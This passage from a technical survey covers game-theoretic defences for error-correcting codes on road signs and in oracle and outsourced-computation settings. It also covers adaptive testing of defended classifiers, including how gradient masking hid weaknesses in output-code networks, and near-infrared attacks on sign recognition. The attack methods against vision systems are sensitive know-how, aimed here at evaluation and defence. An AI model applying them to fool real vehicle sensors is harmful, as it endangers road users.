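The first step removes the choice of sign. Once the attacker has chosen a string, the chance of an alert depends only on that string, while the damage and the cost of the changes depend only on the string's distance from the original codeword. The attacker can therefore pick the best sign for each string without knowing the alert rule. The second step groups strings by their distances to the codewords.

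The number of remaining groups depends on the code. Davydov, Marcugini and Pambianco (2021), in *On the weight distribution of the cosets of MDS codes*, simplified a 1990 formula that applies to Reed-Solomon codes. The formula takes the number of codewords at each distance up to d − 2 from a string and gives the numbers at all greater distances. For the running example, that means counting codewords up to three symbols away. The strings with a mismatch count of 0 form one group, those with a count of 1 form another and those with a count of 2 form two. Strings whose nearest codeword is three symbols away form at most seven groups, and strings whose nearest codeword is four away form one. The billion combinations therefore reduce to at most 12 inequalities.

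### Enlarging the attacker's options

Sayin and colleagues replaced the real attacker with a more powerful one who is easier to describe, rather than count the codewords around each string. They expected codes with up to a million signs to have too many exact groups for that.

The model keeps only a few facts about the distances from the attacker's string to the codewords. If the nearest codeword is within the correction radius, it is the only one within that radius, and the next is at least d minus that distance away. Some codeword always lies within n − k symbols. The model also assumes that at least one codeword lies at every greater distance up to n. Within these constraints, the attacker may place the codewords wherever he likes, as if he could redesign the code around his string.

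His payoff is linear in the numbers of codewords at each distance, so he does best by putting one codeword at each distance where he must and all the others at a single distance. In the running example, this leaves 3, 4, 5, 5 and 4 choices when the nearest codeword is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 symbols away, or 21 in total. The longest list among the six codes they test has 85 entries, so an ordinary computer can easily solve the linear program.

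Any limit on what this stronger attacker can gain also holds for the real one, so the method is safe, but the limit may be far too high to be useful. The enlargement also doesn't save work in the running example, where it replaces at most 12 groups with 21, or for the code [7,5,3], where it replaces three groups with 17.

### Results of the January version

The January version of the paper has two numerical examples, the running code and the longer [15,3,13] code. In both, the attacker's best response to the optimal rule is to replace the whole codeword with another, which takes 5 changes in the first code and 13 in the second. This agrees with the small game, where alerts don't affect a full replacement but remove the advantage of attacks that make fewer changes.

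The alert probabilities in the January version deserve less confidence, because that version gives a detection and a false alarm the same weight. A full copy looks like a genuine sign, so any change to the alert rule changes the probability of detecting the copy and the probability of a false alarm by the same amount. With equal weights, these changes cancel, so the reader's loss against a full copy is the same under every rule. All rules that make the full copy the attacker's best choice are therefore tied.

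Rules that tie on worst-case cost can have very different false alarm rates. With weights of 10, a cost of 1 for each symbol and an error rate of 0.01, a rule that alerts with probability 0.11 at one mismatch and 0.2 at two has the same worst-case cost as a rule that alerts whenever there is a mismatch. The first causes false alarms on 0.8% of genuine signs and the second on 6.8%. The published probabilities are one solution among many, and the one a program returns depends on details of its algorithm. This probably explains why one of the published rules alerts less often at two or three mismatches than at one.

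A designer can break the tie by running a second linear program, which holds the worst-case cost fixed and minimises false alarms. Raising the weight on false alarms slightly above the weight on detections has the same effect.

### Results of the June version

For the June version, Sayin and colleagues computed rules for six codes at four error rates, from 0.01 to 0.2. They report the "conservative cost", the most that the enlarged attacker can inflict, with and without alerts. The costs range from 112 to 1,628,300 without alerts and are much lower with them. In the running example at an error rate of 0.1, alerts reduce the cost from 1,306 to 145.

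The unprotected costs cannot be what a real attacker could inflict. The authors give a weight of 100 to a missed detection, to a wrong or failed reading and to each changed symbol. Without alerts, the reader misses an attack whenever the string decodes, so

- the probability of a missed detection is 1 minus the probability of a decoding failure;
- the probability of a wrong or failed reading is the probability of a decoding failure plus that of a misread.

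The failures cancel when the two are added, and the cost is

100 × (1 + probability of a misread − symbols changed).

A probability is at most 1, so the cost cannot exceed 200. If the attacker changes even one symbol, the cost cannot exceed 100. The attacker therefore does best by leaving the sign alone. The cost is then 100 plus 100 times the probability that natural errors alone cause a misread. For the running example, this is 100.35 at an error rate of 0.1 and almost exactly 100 at 0.01. Using the paper's figures for natural errors, the cost cannot exceed 143 in any of its 24 cases.

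### Where the large numbers come from

The inflated costs come from how the method calculates missed detections. For each codeword, it takes the probability that natural errors move the attacker's string into the region that decodes to that codeword, then adds up these probabilities. The regions of a real code do not overlap, so the sum is at most 1. The enlarged attacker can place codewords so close to his string that their regions would have to overlap, and nothing in the program then keeps the sum from exceeding 1.

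In the running example, his best choice is a string with a mismatch count of 2 and almost all other codewords three symbols away. The formula of Davydov and colleagues gives the real numbers for such a string:

| Distance from the string | Codewords in the real code | Codewords for the enlarged attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 507 |
| 4 | 21 or 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 89 or 95 | 1 |
| 6 | 198 or 194 | 1 |
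| 7 | 202 or 203 | 1 |

At an error rate of 0.1, natural errors move the string into the region of a codeword three symbols away with probability 0.028. These probabilities add up to 14.1 over the 507 such codewords, and the nearest codeword adds 0.6, so the "probability" of a missed detection is 14.7. For a real string of this kind, it is about 0.65. Multiplying 14.7 by 100 and subtracting 160 for the other terms gives 1,314. Sayin and colleagues report 1,306, a difference small enough to come from estimating the effect of natural errors by simulation, as they did.

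The distortion grows with the number of signs. The code [7,5,3] has 32,768 codewords, and the enlarged attacker can put 32,762 of them two symbols away from a string that is one symbol from its nearest codeword. In the real code, 15 codewords lie two symbols from such a string, and no string has more than 21 codewords at that distance. At an error rate of 0.01, the sum of probabilities reaches 89, which accounts for the reported cost of 9,000. The two codes with costs above a million have 1,048,576 codewords each. These costs mainly measure how many signs a code can express and give almost no information about how vulnerable it is.

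### What the reported reductions mean

The false-alarm rates in the June version let us calculate the real cost with alerts as well. The authors set the weight on false alarms equal to the number of signs, to keep false alarms below about 10% wherever the code is reliable. Even if the attacker leaves the sign alone, an alert removes the penalty of 100 for a missed detection, but it adds a penalty equal to the number of signs. In the running example, each alert on an untouched sign therefore adds a net 512 − 100 = 412. With false alarms on 10.8% of signs, the cost rises from about 100 to 145, the figure the authors also report for the enlarged attacker.

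The table gives both sets of costs for an error rate of 0.1.

| Code and number of signs | False alarms | Reported cost, no alerts | Reported cost, alerts | Real cost, no alerts | Real cost, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7,5,3], 32,768 | 48.2% | 55,564 | 16,167 | 111 | 15,900 |
| [7,3,5], 512 | 10.8% | 1,306 | 145 | 100 | 145 |
| [11,5,7], 1,048,576 | 7.1% | 1,331,300 | 88,599 | 100 | 74,300 |
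| [11,3,9], 4,096 | 1.5% | 6,836 | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| [15,5,11], 1,048,576 | 1.1% | 1,628,300 | 39,194 | 100 | 11,200 |
| [15,3,13], 4,096 | 0.2% | 7,718 | 107 | 100 | 107 |

Against the real attacker, the alerts increase the loss in every row. With these weights, the best rule for all six codes is never to alert, because an attack can cause a loss of at most 200 and a single false alarm causes a loss of at least 512. The published rules guard against attacks that the codes make impossible. In the running example, the false-alarm rate of 10.8% corresponds to alerting about 85% of the time at a count of 2, where the 507 imaginary codewords would cause harm.

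The reported limits are still valid because the real cost never exceeds them. But in 14 of the 24 cases, the limit with alerts is above 200, so an agency could guarantee a lower cost by switching the alerts off.

The reductions show that the linear program works as a calculation and can handle a million signs. They don't show whether alerts reduce the harm from real attacks on these codes, because the result depends on the weights. The June weights leave the attacker almost no reason to attack. In the small game, the attacker's penalty per symbol is only a tenth of the value of a misread, and alerts lower his best payoff from 7 to 5.

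Sayin and colleagues note that tighter conditions on the attacker would give better limits but require more computation. For the two seven-symbol codes, they would require less, because there are fewer exact groups than enlarged ones. For the longer codes, an agency would have to count the codewords near each kind of string, up to 11 symbols away for [15,3,13]. In the meantime, a simple improvement would be to cap the probability of a missed detection at 1 in the program. Without alerts, this alone would bring every cost below 200.

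## Extending the guarantee when the adversary controls most inputs

A vehicle reads a single string from a road sign. Other systems combine several reports of one quantity, such as a temperature from five sensors or a price from five websites. How well they withstand an adversary depends mainly on how many of the reports the adversary controls.

### The honest-majority limit

Asking N sources for the same number is a repetition code, in which each codeword is one value repeated N times. Any two different codewords differ in all N places, so the minimum distance is N and the correction radius is (N − 1)/2, rounded down. A system with five sensors can therefore correct up to two false readings.

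Honest sensors rarely agree exactly, so engineers often take the median, or middle value. Suppose three honest thermometers read 19.8, 20.0 and 20.3 degrees, and an adversary sets two others to 90. The median is 20.3, which is an honest reading. If the adversary also takes over one of the three honest thermometers and sets it to 90, the median becomes 90.

No other rule can do better. A collector that sees two readings near 20 and three at 90 might be in a cool room with three false sensors or a hot room with two. The readings are the same in both cases, so a rule that identifies the hot room correctly will misjudge the cool one.

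Reed-Solomon codes have a stricter version of the same limit. If the code turns K values into N symbols and f of the symbols are false, correction is certain only if

f ≤ (N − K)/2.

With h = N − f honest symbols, this condition is the same as h ≥ f + K, so the honest symbols must outnumber the false ones by at least K. A repetition code is the case K = 1. In the running example, N = 7 and K = 3, so the limit is again two false symbols. If h is at least K but less than f + K, the collector can detect an error but cannot be sure of correcting it. With fewer than K honest symbols, the adversary can complete a false codeword, as in the five-symbol attack on the stop sign.

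Beyond the limit, a worst-case adversary can stop the system from producing any answer. Suppose a collector receives two reports, one honest and one from an adversary, and knows that an honest report is never more than Δ from the true value. Two honest reports differ by at most 2Δ, so the collector could reject any pair that differs by more. But then an adversary can get every pair rejected by always sending a number far from the true value.

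### The game of coding

In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) argue that this adversary is too pessimistic for systems that pay people for accepted reports. Their two intended applications involve blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. Programs on a blockchain have very little computing power, so they send heavy work, such as training a machine-learning model, to outside volunteers. They also cannot look up facts such as market prices, so they depend on services called oracles that collect reports from outside. Anyone can volunteer, often under several names, so nobody can guarantee an honest majority.

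A later tutorial by Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), also called *Game of Coding*, compares other ways to check outsourced work. Volunteers can attach a cryptographic proof to each result, but producing the proof can take more computation than the work itself. The program can instead accept results provisionally and let others challenge them, but may then have to wait several days for challenges. Neither method works well when rounding and other approximations make honest results differ slightly. An oracle has a further difficulty because an honest source cannot prove that a price is right.

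The basic game has one honest source, one adversary and a collector:

1. The collector announces a threshold η of at least 2.
2. The honest source reports the true value plus an error. In the simplest case, every error between −Δ and Δ is equally likely.
3. The adversary, who knows the true value and η but not the honest error, reports any number he likes.
4. If the two reports differ by at most ηΔ, the collector accepts them and takes their midpoint as its estimate. Otherwise it rejects both.

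The collector does not know which report is honest. Its payoff rises with the probability of acceptance and falls with the mean squared error of the estimates it accepts. The adversary's payoff rises with both the probability of acceptance and the error. Both sides therefore want the reports accepted, but only the collector wants the estimates to be accurate. The adversary wants acceptance because he earns a fee and because he can influence an estimate only if the collector makes one. An adversary who has distorted a price might also profit by trading on it.

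The collector moves first because its rule is public code on the blockchain, so the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that no other estimate does noticeably better than the midpoint against the adversary's best strategies, provided the true value could lie anywhere in a range much wider than Δ.

### Finding the equilibrium

The adversary may draw his report from any probability distribution, so he has infinitely many strategies. The 2024 paper reduces the problem to a search over two numbers. For each threshold η and acceptance probability α, it finds the largest mean squared error the adversary can cause while keeping the acceptance probability at least α. This gives one curve for each threshold, and the curves do not depend on anyone's payoff.

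A rational adversary always chooses a point on the curve, because at any point below it he could cause more error with the same chance of acceptance. For each threshold, the collector works out which point the adversary would choose, and then picks the threshold that gives the collector the best result.

With uniform honest errors, the curve is easy to derive. Suppose the adversary reports a value zΔ above the true one, with z between η − 1 and η + 1. The collector accepts if the honest error is at least (z − η)Δ, which has probability α = (η + 1 − z)/2. The honest errors that lead to acceptance average (1 − α)Δ, so the midpoint is too high by an average of (η + 2 − 3α)Δ/2. Adding the remaining spread of the honest error gives

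mean squared error = Δ² × [(η + 2 − 3α)² + α²/3]/4.

Reporting the same distance below the true value has the same effect in the other direction. (At thresholds below 8/3, an adversary who wants a high chance of acceptance does slightly better by mixing two distances, but this does not affect the example below.)

Suppose an oracle is collecting a price that the honest source knows to within $1, so Δ is 1. In the paper's first example, the collector's payoff is 25α minus the mean squared error, where α is the probability of acceptance. The adversary's payoff is the logarithm of the mean squared error plus ¾ of the logarithm of α. This adversary would halve his chance of acceptance only if doing so raised the mean squared error by more than about 68%.

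Substituting the curve into the adversary's payoff and maximising over α gives α = 0.092(η + 2), provided this is at most 1. The mean squared error is then 0.132(η + 2)², so a looser threshold raises both the chance of acceptance and the error. The collector's payoff is 2.31(η + 2) − 0.132(η + 2)², which is highest when η is about 6.76. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, who search in steps of 0.25, report 6.75.

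| Threshold η | Distance of the adversary's report from the true price | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.26 | 37% | 2.10 | 7.1 |
| 4 | $3.89 | 55% | 4.73 | 9.1 |
| 6.75 | $6.14 | 81% | 10.07 | 10.1 |
| 8 | $7.16 | 92% | 13.15 | 9.9 |
| 10 | $9.00 | 100% | 20.33 | 4.7 |

At the best threshold, if the true price is $100, the adversary reports either $106.14 or $93.86. Suppose he reports $106.14. If the honest source reports $100.50, the reports are $5.64 apart, so the collector accepts them and estimates the price at $103.32. If the honest source reports $99.20, they are $6.94 apart, and the collector rejects both.

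The collector gets an answer 81% of the time instead of 37%, but the typical error rises from $1.45 to $3.17. By comparison, the honest source is never wrong by more than $1. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the number 25 in the collector's payoff. If that number were below about 11, the strict threshold of 2 would be best.

### What depends on the adversary's motives

Whatever the adversary wants, an accepted estimate is never wrong by more than (1 + η/2)Δ, because the honest report is within Δ of the true value and the midpoint of two accepted reports is within ηΔ/2 of either of them. This bound is $2 at the strict threshold and about $4.38 at η = 6.75. The chance of acceptance has no such guarantee, because an adversary who wants the collector to reject everything can always make it do so.

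The best threshold also depends on how much the adversary wants to be accepted, so the collector takes a risk when it relies on an assumption about this. Suppose acceptance has a weight of ¼ in the adversary's payoff instead of ¾, but the collector does not know this and keeps its threshold at 6.75. The adversary then moves further from the true price. The chance of acceptance falls to 33%, the mean squared error rises to 15.1 and the collector's payoff drops from 10.1 to −7.0. The strict threshold, now the best choice, would have given the collector 0.6.

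The logarithm in the adversary's payoff also matters. It falls without limit as the chance of acceptance, α, approaches zero, so this adversary would never give up acceptance entirely. In another example in the 2024 paper, the payoff contains the logarithm of α + 0.3, which stays finite when α is zero. The equilibrium threshold in that example is 2, and the collector never accepts anything. A threshold above about 5.2 would lead the adversary to seek acceptance again, but the mean squared error would then be about 13, and this collector values certain acceptance at only 1.

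This adversary still gained something from acceptance, but not enough. If he places no value on acceptance, decoding fails at equilibrium, as the 2026 tutorial acknowledges, and the result is the same as in classical coding theory.

### More than two reports

In a Sybil attack, an adversary opens many accounts to try to outvote the honest source. With more than two reports, the collector accepts if the highest and lowest differ by at most ηΔ, and takes their midpoint. Extra identities then gain the adversary nothing, for reasons given in the tutorial, so one honest source is enough however many false ones there are.

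Copies of a report do not change the highest or lowest value, so in the price example a hundred reports of $106.14 have the same effect as one. If the adversary supplies both extremes, the honest report lies between them, and the estimate usually moves closer to the truth. For example, if the honest report is $100.50 and the adversary adds a report of $99.50 to his report of $106.14, the collector still accepts, but the estimate falls from $103.32 to $102.82.

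The error limit of (1 + η/2)Δ also holds for any number of reports, as long as one of them is honest. A median never rejects reports, so it always gives an answer, but its error has no such limit when most reports are false. The game of coding keeps the error within the limit by sometimes rejecting the reports, in which case it gives no answer.

But adding honest sources does not always help, because the collector does not know how many there are and sets its threshold as if there were only one, while the adversary knows the number and adapts. In the price example, a second honest source with an independent error does help. It makes the adversary move closer, to $5.75 from the true price, where he is certain of acceptance. The mean squared error falls to 7.4, and the collector's payoff rises from 10.1 to 17.6.

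The result is different if the weight on acceptance in the adversary's payoff is ¼ and the collector's payoff is the chance of acceptance divided by the square root of the mean squared error. The second example in the 2024 paper uses these payoffs and gives a threshold of 3.75, although every threshold from 2 to about 25 does equally well there. At 3.75, a second honest source reduces the chance of acceptance from 21% to 12%, because the adversary's report now has to be close enough to both honest reports and he does not move his report far enough toward them to compensate. The estimates improve a little, but the collector's payoff falls from 0.084 to 0.052. The tutorial recommends checking for this before relying on a threshold designed for one honest source.

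### When the collector does not know the adversary's payoff

A collector rarely knows how an adversary weighs causing error against having its reports accepted. In *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary*, Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2025) show that the collector can learn a good threshold by trying each of a range of thresholds many times and counting how often it accepts the reports.

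The collector can infer its errors from the curve, even though it never finds out the true value and so cannot measure them directly. If it accepts 80.7% of reports at a threshold of 6.75, a rational adversary must be causing a mean squared error of 10.07, whatever his payoff. The collector can then calculate its own payoff at each threshold and choose the best. With enough rounds, the result is as close to the best possible payoff as the designer wants, with as high a probability as desired. The proof assumes that payoffs change only gradually with the threshold, apart from a limited number of jumps.

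It also assumes a myopic adversary, who maximises his payoff in each round and ignores later ones. A patient adversary could make only loose thresholds seem to work by sending wild numbers whenever the threshold is strict, then profit once the collector has settled on a loose one. The tutorial lists defence against such an adversary as an open problem. The curve would still bound the collector's errors in the trial rounds, since it gives the largest possible error at each acceptance rate, but the acceptance rates in those rounds would be a poor guide to later ones.

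Trying out bad thresholds reduces the payoff of a system already in use, so Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning from Acceptance*, measure regret, the total payoff lost over all rounds compared with using the best threshold throughout. Their method gradually favors the thresholds that look most promising but still tests the others occasionally. They prove that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, again with a myopic adversary.

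In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, scaled so that the best threshold earns 1 per round and the worst earns 0, the 2025 method's regret was 14,059 and the new method's was 8,853. The new method still lost an average of about 9% of that range per round. Nearly all of the 2025 method's regret came from the 45,920 rounds it spent on trials. The threshold it finally chose, 10.6, earned nearly as much as the best one, 12.7.

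### Vectors, informed adversaries and repeated training

Outsourced machine learning work usually produces a long list of numbers instead of one. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, February 2026) solves the game for two such reports. The honest error is now a random point in a ball of radius Δ, and the collector accepts if the reports are at most ηΔ apart. The adversary does best by choosing a point at a fixed distance from the true value in a random direction, or sometimes by mixing two distances. This version again assumes that the collector knows the adversary's payoff.

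The earlier papers also assume that the adversary draws his error from the same distribution whatever the true value is. A real adversary might distort high prices differently from low ones. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, July 2026) proves that this gains him nothing. The acceptance test and the error of the midpoint depend only on how far the reports are from the true value, so an adversary who averages his different distributions into one gets the same chance of acceptance and the same mean squared error.

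The proof requires that the adversary cannot see the honest error before he reports. If he could, he would place his report exactly ηΔ from the honest one, on the side that makes the estimate worse. In the price example, the collector would then be certain to accept his report, and the mean squared error would rise from 10.07 to 15.1. A collector should therefore keep each report hidden until all reports have arrived.

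*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to training, where the collector needs many results in succession. At each step, the collector asks volunteers for the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model to reduce its error. It adjusts the model only if it accepts the reports. Its threshold for acceptance starts loose and tightens over time. Gradients are usually large early in training, so the collector can tolerate large errors in return for frequent updates. Later the gradients shrink, and the same errors would outweigh them.

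In experiments, mostly with one honest volunteer and one adversary, this method worked better than the fixed thresholds tested. The largest model was an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The method also provably converges at essentially the same rate as ordinary training if the collector knows the size of the current gradient. In practice, the collector has to estimate that size from earlier reports.

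A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the adversary's errors cancel out on average. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues justify this by noting that the equilibrium strategies in earlier papers are symmetric, and they leave adversaries who push persistently in one direction to future work. But when the estimate is the midpoint, the adversary's payoff depends only on the distance between his report and the true value, so even a myopic adversary loses nothing by pushing the same way every time. The convergence result therefore depends on him choosing a harmless strategy when a harmful one has the same payoff. The same applies to the oracle, where an adversary who always reports $6.14 too high keeps accepted prices about $3.16 too high on average.

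All of these results are for repetition codes. The July 2026 paper says the tutorial extended the framework to linear codes, which include Reed-Solomon codes, but the tutorial only raises the questions such an extension would have to answer. Nobody can yet apply the game of coding to a code like the one on the signs.

### Which attacks on physical sensors would qualify

In the sign game, the cap on the attacker's gain holds whatever his real aims are, because it is calculated for the worst case under the stated costs. The game of coding can produce an answer when most inputs are false, which the sign game is not designed to do, but only because the adversary also wants the collector to accept his report.

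Akbari Nodehi and colleagues study decentralised computing and data oracles, not attacks on physical sensors. Extending their guarantee to sensors is an inference from their incentive condition, and whether it holds depends on what the attacker gains if the system discards the readings.

Some attackers would gain nothing if the system rejected their input. For example, the owner of a private weather station might earn a fee for each accepted reading and hold an insurance policy that pays out in a drought. He wants to underreport rain, but a rejected report earns him no fee and does not affect the insurance payout. Someone who fakes satellite-navigation signals to lead a ship gradually off course would also gain nothing if the crew stopped trusting the signals, because they would navigate by other means.

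Other attackers want the system to reject its readings. They might jam a radar, dazzle a camera with a laser, or feed nonsense to a factory's sensors to force a shutdown. Loosening the threshold doesn't help against these attackers and allows larger errors.

Many attacks on vehicles fall between these cases. An attacker may be equally satisfied whether a car misjudges the distance to an obstacle or stops in the middle of a motorway. His payoff resembles the one with α + 0.3, where some interest in acceptance was not enough. A designer who cannot rule out such an attacker should assume that he places no value on acceptance.

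Even with the right incentives, the limit on the size of accepted errors holds only if at least one sensor stays within its stated error, and fog or dirt can push an honest sensor outside it. The errors that the game allows may also be too large for a vehicle. With two distance sensors each accurate to half a metre, a threshold of 6.75 would accept readings almost 3.4 metres apart and allow an estimate that is wrong by up to 2.2 metres. A rough price may be better than none for an oracle, but for automatic braking it is probably better to keep the strict threshold and make sure the car can slow down safely when its sensors disagree.

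## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

The limits on damage in the last two sections are calculated from a model, so they hold only as far as the real system behaves like that model. An agency therefore has to test the system it builds, and many common tests would miss a strategic error.

### Tests that miss strategic errors

Suppose an agency tests the running example's code by giving each symbol a one-in-a-hundred chance of random error. About four readings in a million will then be misreads, so a test of 100,000 readings has a two-in-three chance of finding none. But at the same error rate, the sticker that produces 0023100 succeeds 95% of the time.

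A noise test is equally misleading for a neural network, because networks withstand much larger random changes than designed ones.

Testing with attacks designed for an undefended system can mislead even more, because it looks like a security test. For example, suppose a vehicle always alerts at a mismatch count of 2. Against a vehicle that never alerts, an attacker does best by changing three symbols, and the alert rule catches nearly every such attack. A tester who tried only that attack would report an excellent defence, but an attacker who knows the rule copies all five symbols and rarely causes an alert.

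### The adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks against it:

1. The developers fix the defence, including every threshold and alert probability.
2. They disclose it to the testers, who receive the code, the alert rule and the weights of any neural network. The testers do not learn things that a real attacker could not, such as the outcome of each random draw.
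3. The testers set a limit on what an attacker may change and search for the most damaging attack within it. If one method fails, they find out why and try another.
4. They report the worst result. An image or sign counts as safe only if it withstands every attack they tried.

If the developers then repair a weakness, the test has to start again, because an attacker can respond to the repair.

The third step takes the most skill. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would alter the output. Some defences make the gradient useless without making the network harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. Attackers who cannot see the network's weights do not use the gradient, so they sometimes get past these defences when attackers who can see the weights do not.

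For this reason, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, want developers to test against both kinds of attacker. Their attacker sends images to the defended network, trains a copy on the network's outputs and designs attacks on the copy. Seven of the nine defences they tested improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

### What a test can prove

A test gives a lower bound on the possible damage. If testers find an attack that works 60% of the time, the best attack works at least that often. An effective attack may still exist even if they find none. A sticker that fails in 300 independent readings probably has a success rate below 1%, but a different sticker may work more often.

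Solving the game gives an upper bound on the attacker's payoff, but only for attacks the model includes. In the small game, alert probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 keep that payoff to 5 or less. If testers find an attack with a higher payoff, one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

For example, if the vehicle derives its "random" alert from the received string, about 80% of the strings with a mismatch count of 2 never trigger an alert. The testers would soon find such a string, and the three-symbol attack would then have a payoff of 10 − 3 = 7.

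If the best attack the testers find earns much less than the upper bound, either they have missed a better attack or the bound is too loose, and the test alone cannot show which.

### Output codes for neural networks

The clearest example of why adaptive testing matters is a defence that borrowed error correction for neural networks. An ordinary classifier has one output for each class. With an error-correcting output code, each class has a codeword of bits, which the network is trained to output. The decoder chooses the class whose codeword best matches the output. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced the method in the 1990s to reduce ordinary mistakes. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, found that it also seemed to protect against image changes designed to cause mistakes. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection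 of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Any two of their codewords differ in half of the bits. With 16 bits, the minimum distance is 8, so the code can correct three wrong bits. With 32 bits it can correct seven, and with 64 bits fifteen.

No code for ten classes can do much better. At any position, at most 25 of the 45 pairs of codewords can differ, which happens when five codewords have a 0 there and five have a 1. The average pair therefore differs in at most 25/45, or about 56%, of the positions, and the minimum distance cannot exceed this average.

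The next table shows the accuracy that Verma and Swami reported on CIFAR-10. The designed changes alter each colour value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in many small steps while staying within that limit.

| Network | Unaltered images | Random noise up to 0.1 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
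| Ordinary | 86.4% | 81.5% | 7.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.1% | 85.6% | 47.0% |
| 32-bit output code | 89.1% | 86.9% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit output code | 89.6% | 87.5% | 60.1% |

The output codes appeared to beat adversarial training, the leading defence, and to improve accuracy on unaltered images as well.

### The attacks of 2020

Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry tested the defence adaptively in 2020 and reduced the 57.4% to less than 5% with the same limit of 0.031, as Philippon and Gagné (2023) report in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*.

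The weakness was gradient masking. The decoder passes each output through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is almost flat for large inputs (at 10, its slope is about eight billionths), so a gradient calculated through it there is practically zero and gives a standard attack no direction to follow. The 2020 attack avoided the problem by using the outputs before they reach tanh.

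Verma and Swami checked for gradient masking by raising the limit on changes until accuracy fell almost to zero. They took this as "crucial evidence" that the robustness was genuine. Their defence passed the check and still failed, so the check cannot replace an adapted attack.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, set themselves a harder goal, which was to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Their attack concentrates on whichever output bit is furthest from the wrong class's codeword. They compared it with a well-known attack that they had modified only slightly to suit the decoder, using 300 images from each collection:

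| Images | Success of the slightly modified attack | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 42.3% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 57.6% | 72.3% |

A tester who used only the first attack would conclude that the network resists 58% of attacks on traffic signs, when it resists at most 7%. The changes to signs and photographs were small, typically about 3 steps out of 255, but those to digits were closer to 20. Zhang and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so these rates are not directly comparable with the fall from 57.4% to 5%.

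Verma and Swami had also hoped that a fooled network would be unsure of its answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can make it confident by pushing the outputs further towards the wrong codeword. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in the wrong class rose to 99.3%, higher than its 90.8% confidence in the right class for unaltered images. The attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%. Copying all five symbols has the same effect on a road sign, because it removes the mismatches that would have been a warning.

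### Why the output bits fail together

A correction radius of three helps only if it is hard for an attacker to flip four bits. In a neural network, one small change to the image can flip many bits because they depend on the same features.

To reduce this risk, Verma and Swami divided the output bits equally among four separate networks. But the code is guaranteed to correct errors in just under a quarter of the bits, so it may fail if a single network gets all its bits wrong, however long the codewords are.

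Suppose each of 16 bits is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, more than three bits are wrong in 6.8% of cases. If the bits instead fail together in four independent groups of four, more than three are wrong whenever any group fails, which is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, even though each bit's error rate is still 10%.

Giving every bit its own network helps, but the benefit is limited because all the networks receive the same image. If a change of length r is enough to flip any one bit, and each bit responds to a different direction of change, at right angles to the others, then flipping m bits takes a change of length √m × r, by Pythagoras' theorem. Flipping four bits therefore takes only twice the change needed to flip one, and flipping sixteen takes only four times as much. If the directions overlap, the attacker needs an even smaller change.

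Printed symbols differ from output codes because a sticker that covers two symbols does not change a third, so the number of wrong symbols depends directly on how much of the sign the attacker alters. The failure of output codes is therefore not evidence against the correction radius of a printed code.

### Repairs to output codes

Philippon and Gagné gave each bit a fully separate network and tested the result with attacks based on those of 2020. With the CIFAR-10 limit still at 0.031, a 16-bit code had an accuracy of 1.4% when groups of four bits shared their early layers, 7.1% when pairs shared them and 26.4% when every bit had its own network. Sixteen ordinary networks that combined their votes scored almost zero, so the gain did not come merely from using more networks.

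Longer codes did not help. The 32-bit and 64-bit versions with separate networks scored 25.0% and 23.6%, although they can correct seven and fifteen wrong bits instead of three. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the longer codes gave the networks more similar tasks, which made them easier to fool at the same time.

Adversarially training each network separately raised the 16-bit code's accuracy under attack to 41.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 85.8% to 80.7%. The 41.6% is less certain than the 26.4% because it comes from two attacks instead of ten.

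In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) let the network learn its codewords from the images. Their results show why a tester should report the worst attack. One version classified 40.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a single-step attack, but only 3.2% under the multi-step PGD attack. Their most robust version classified 14.5% correctly under PGD. On German traffic signs, it classified 13% correctly under PGD and 58% when the signs were unaltered, compared with 92% of unaltered signs for an ordinary network.

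The tests of the 2025 codes used only standard attacks, and the published results do not state how large the attacker's changes could be. An attack adapted to these codes might lower the figures, so they do not show that the 2025 codes improve on those of 2023.

### Near-infrared attacks on real signs

Testing attacks on image files leaves out the effects of distance, weather and the camera. Two groups recently tested attacks on real signs using near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record.

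In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns onto signs to make a classifier misclassify a sign as a particular wrong one, misclassify it as any wrong one, or miss it altogether. They tried ten patterns for each of five goals. All of them worked indoors, and eight to ten of each set worked outdoors. When they drove past at 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 98% of the video frames, depending on the goal.

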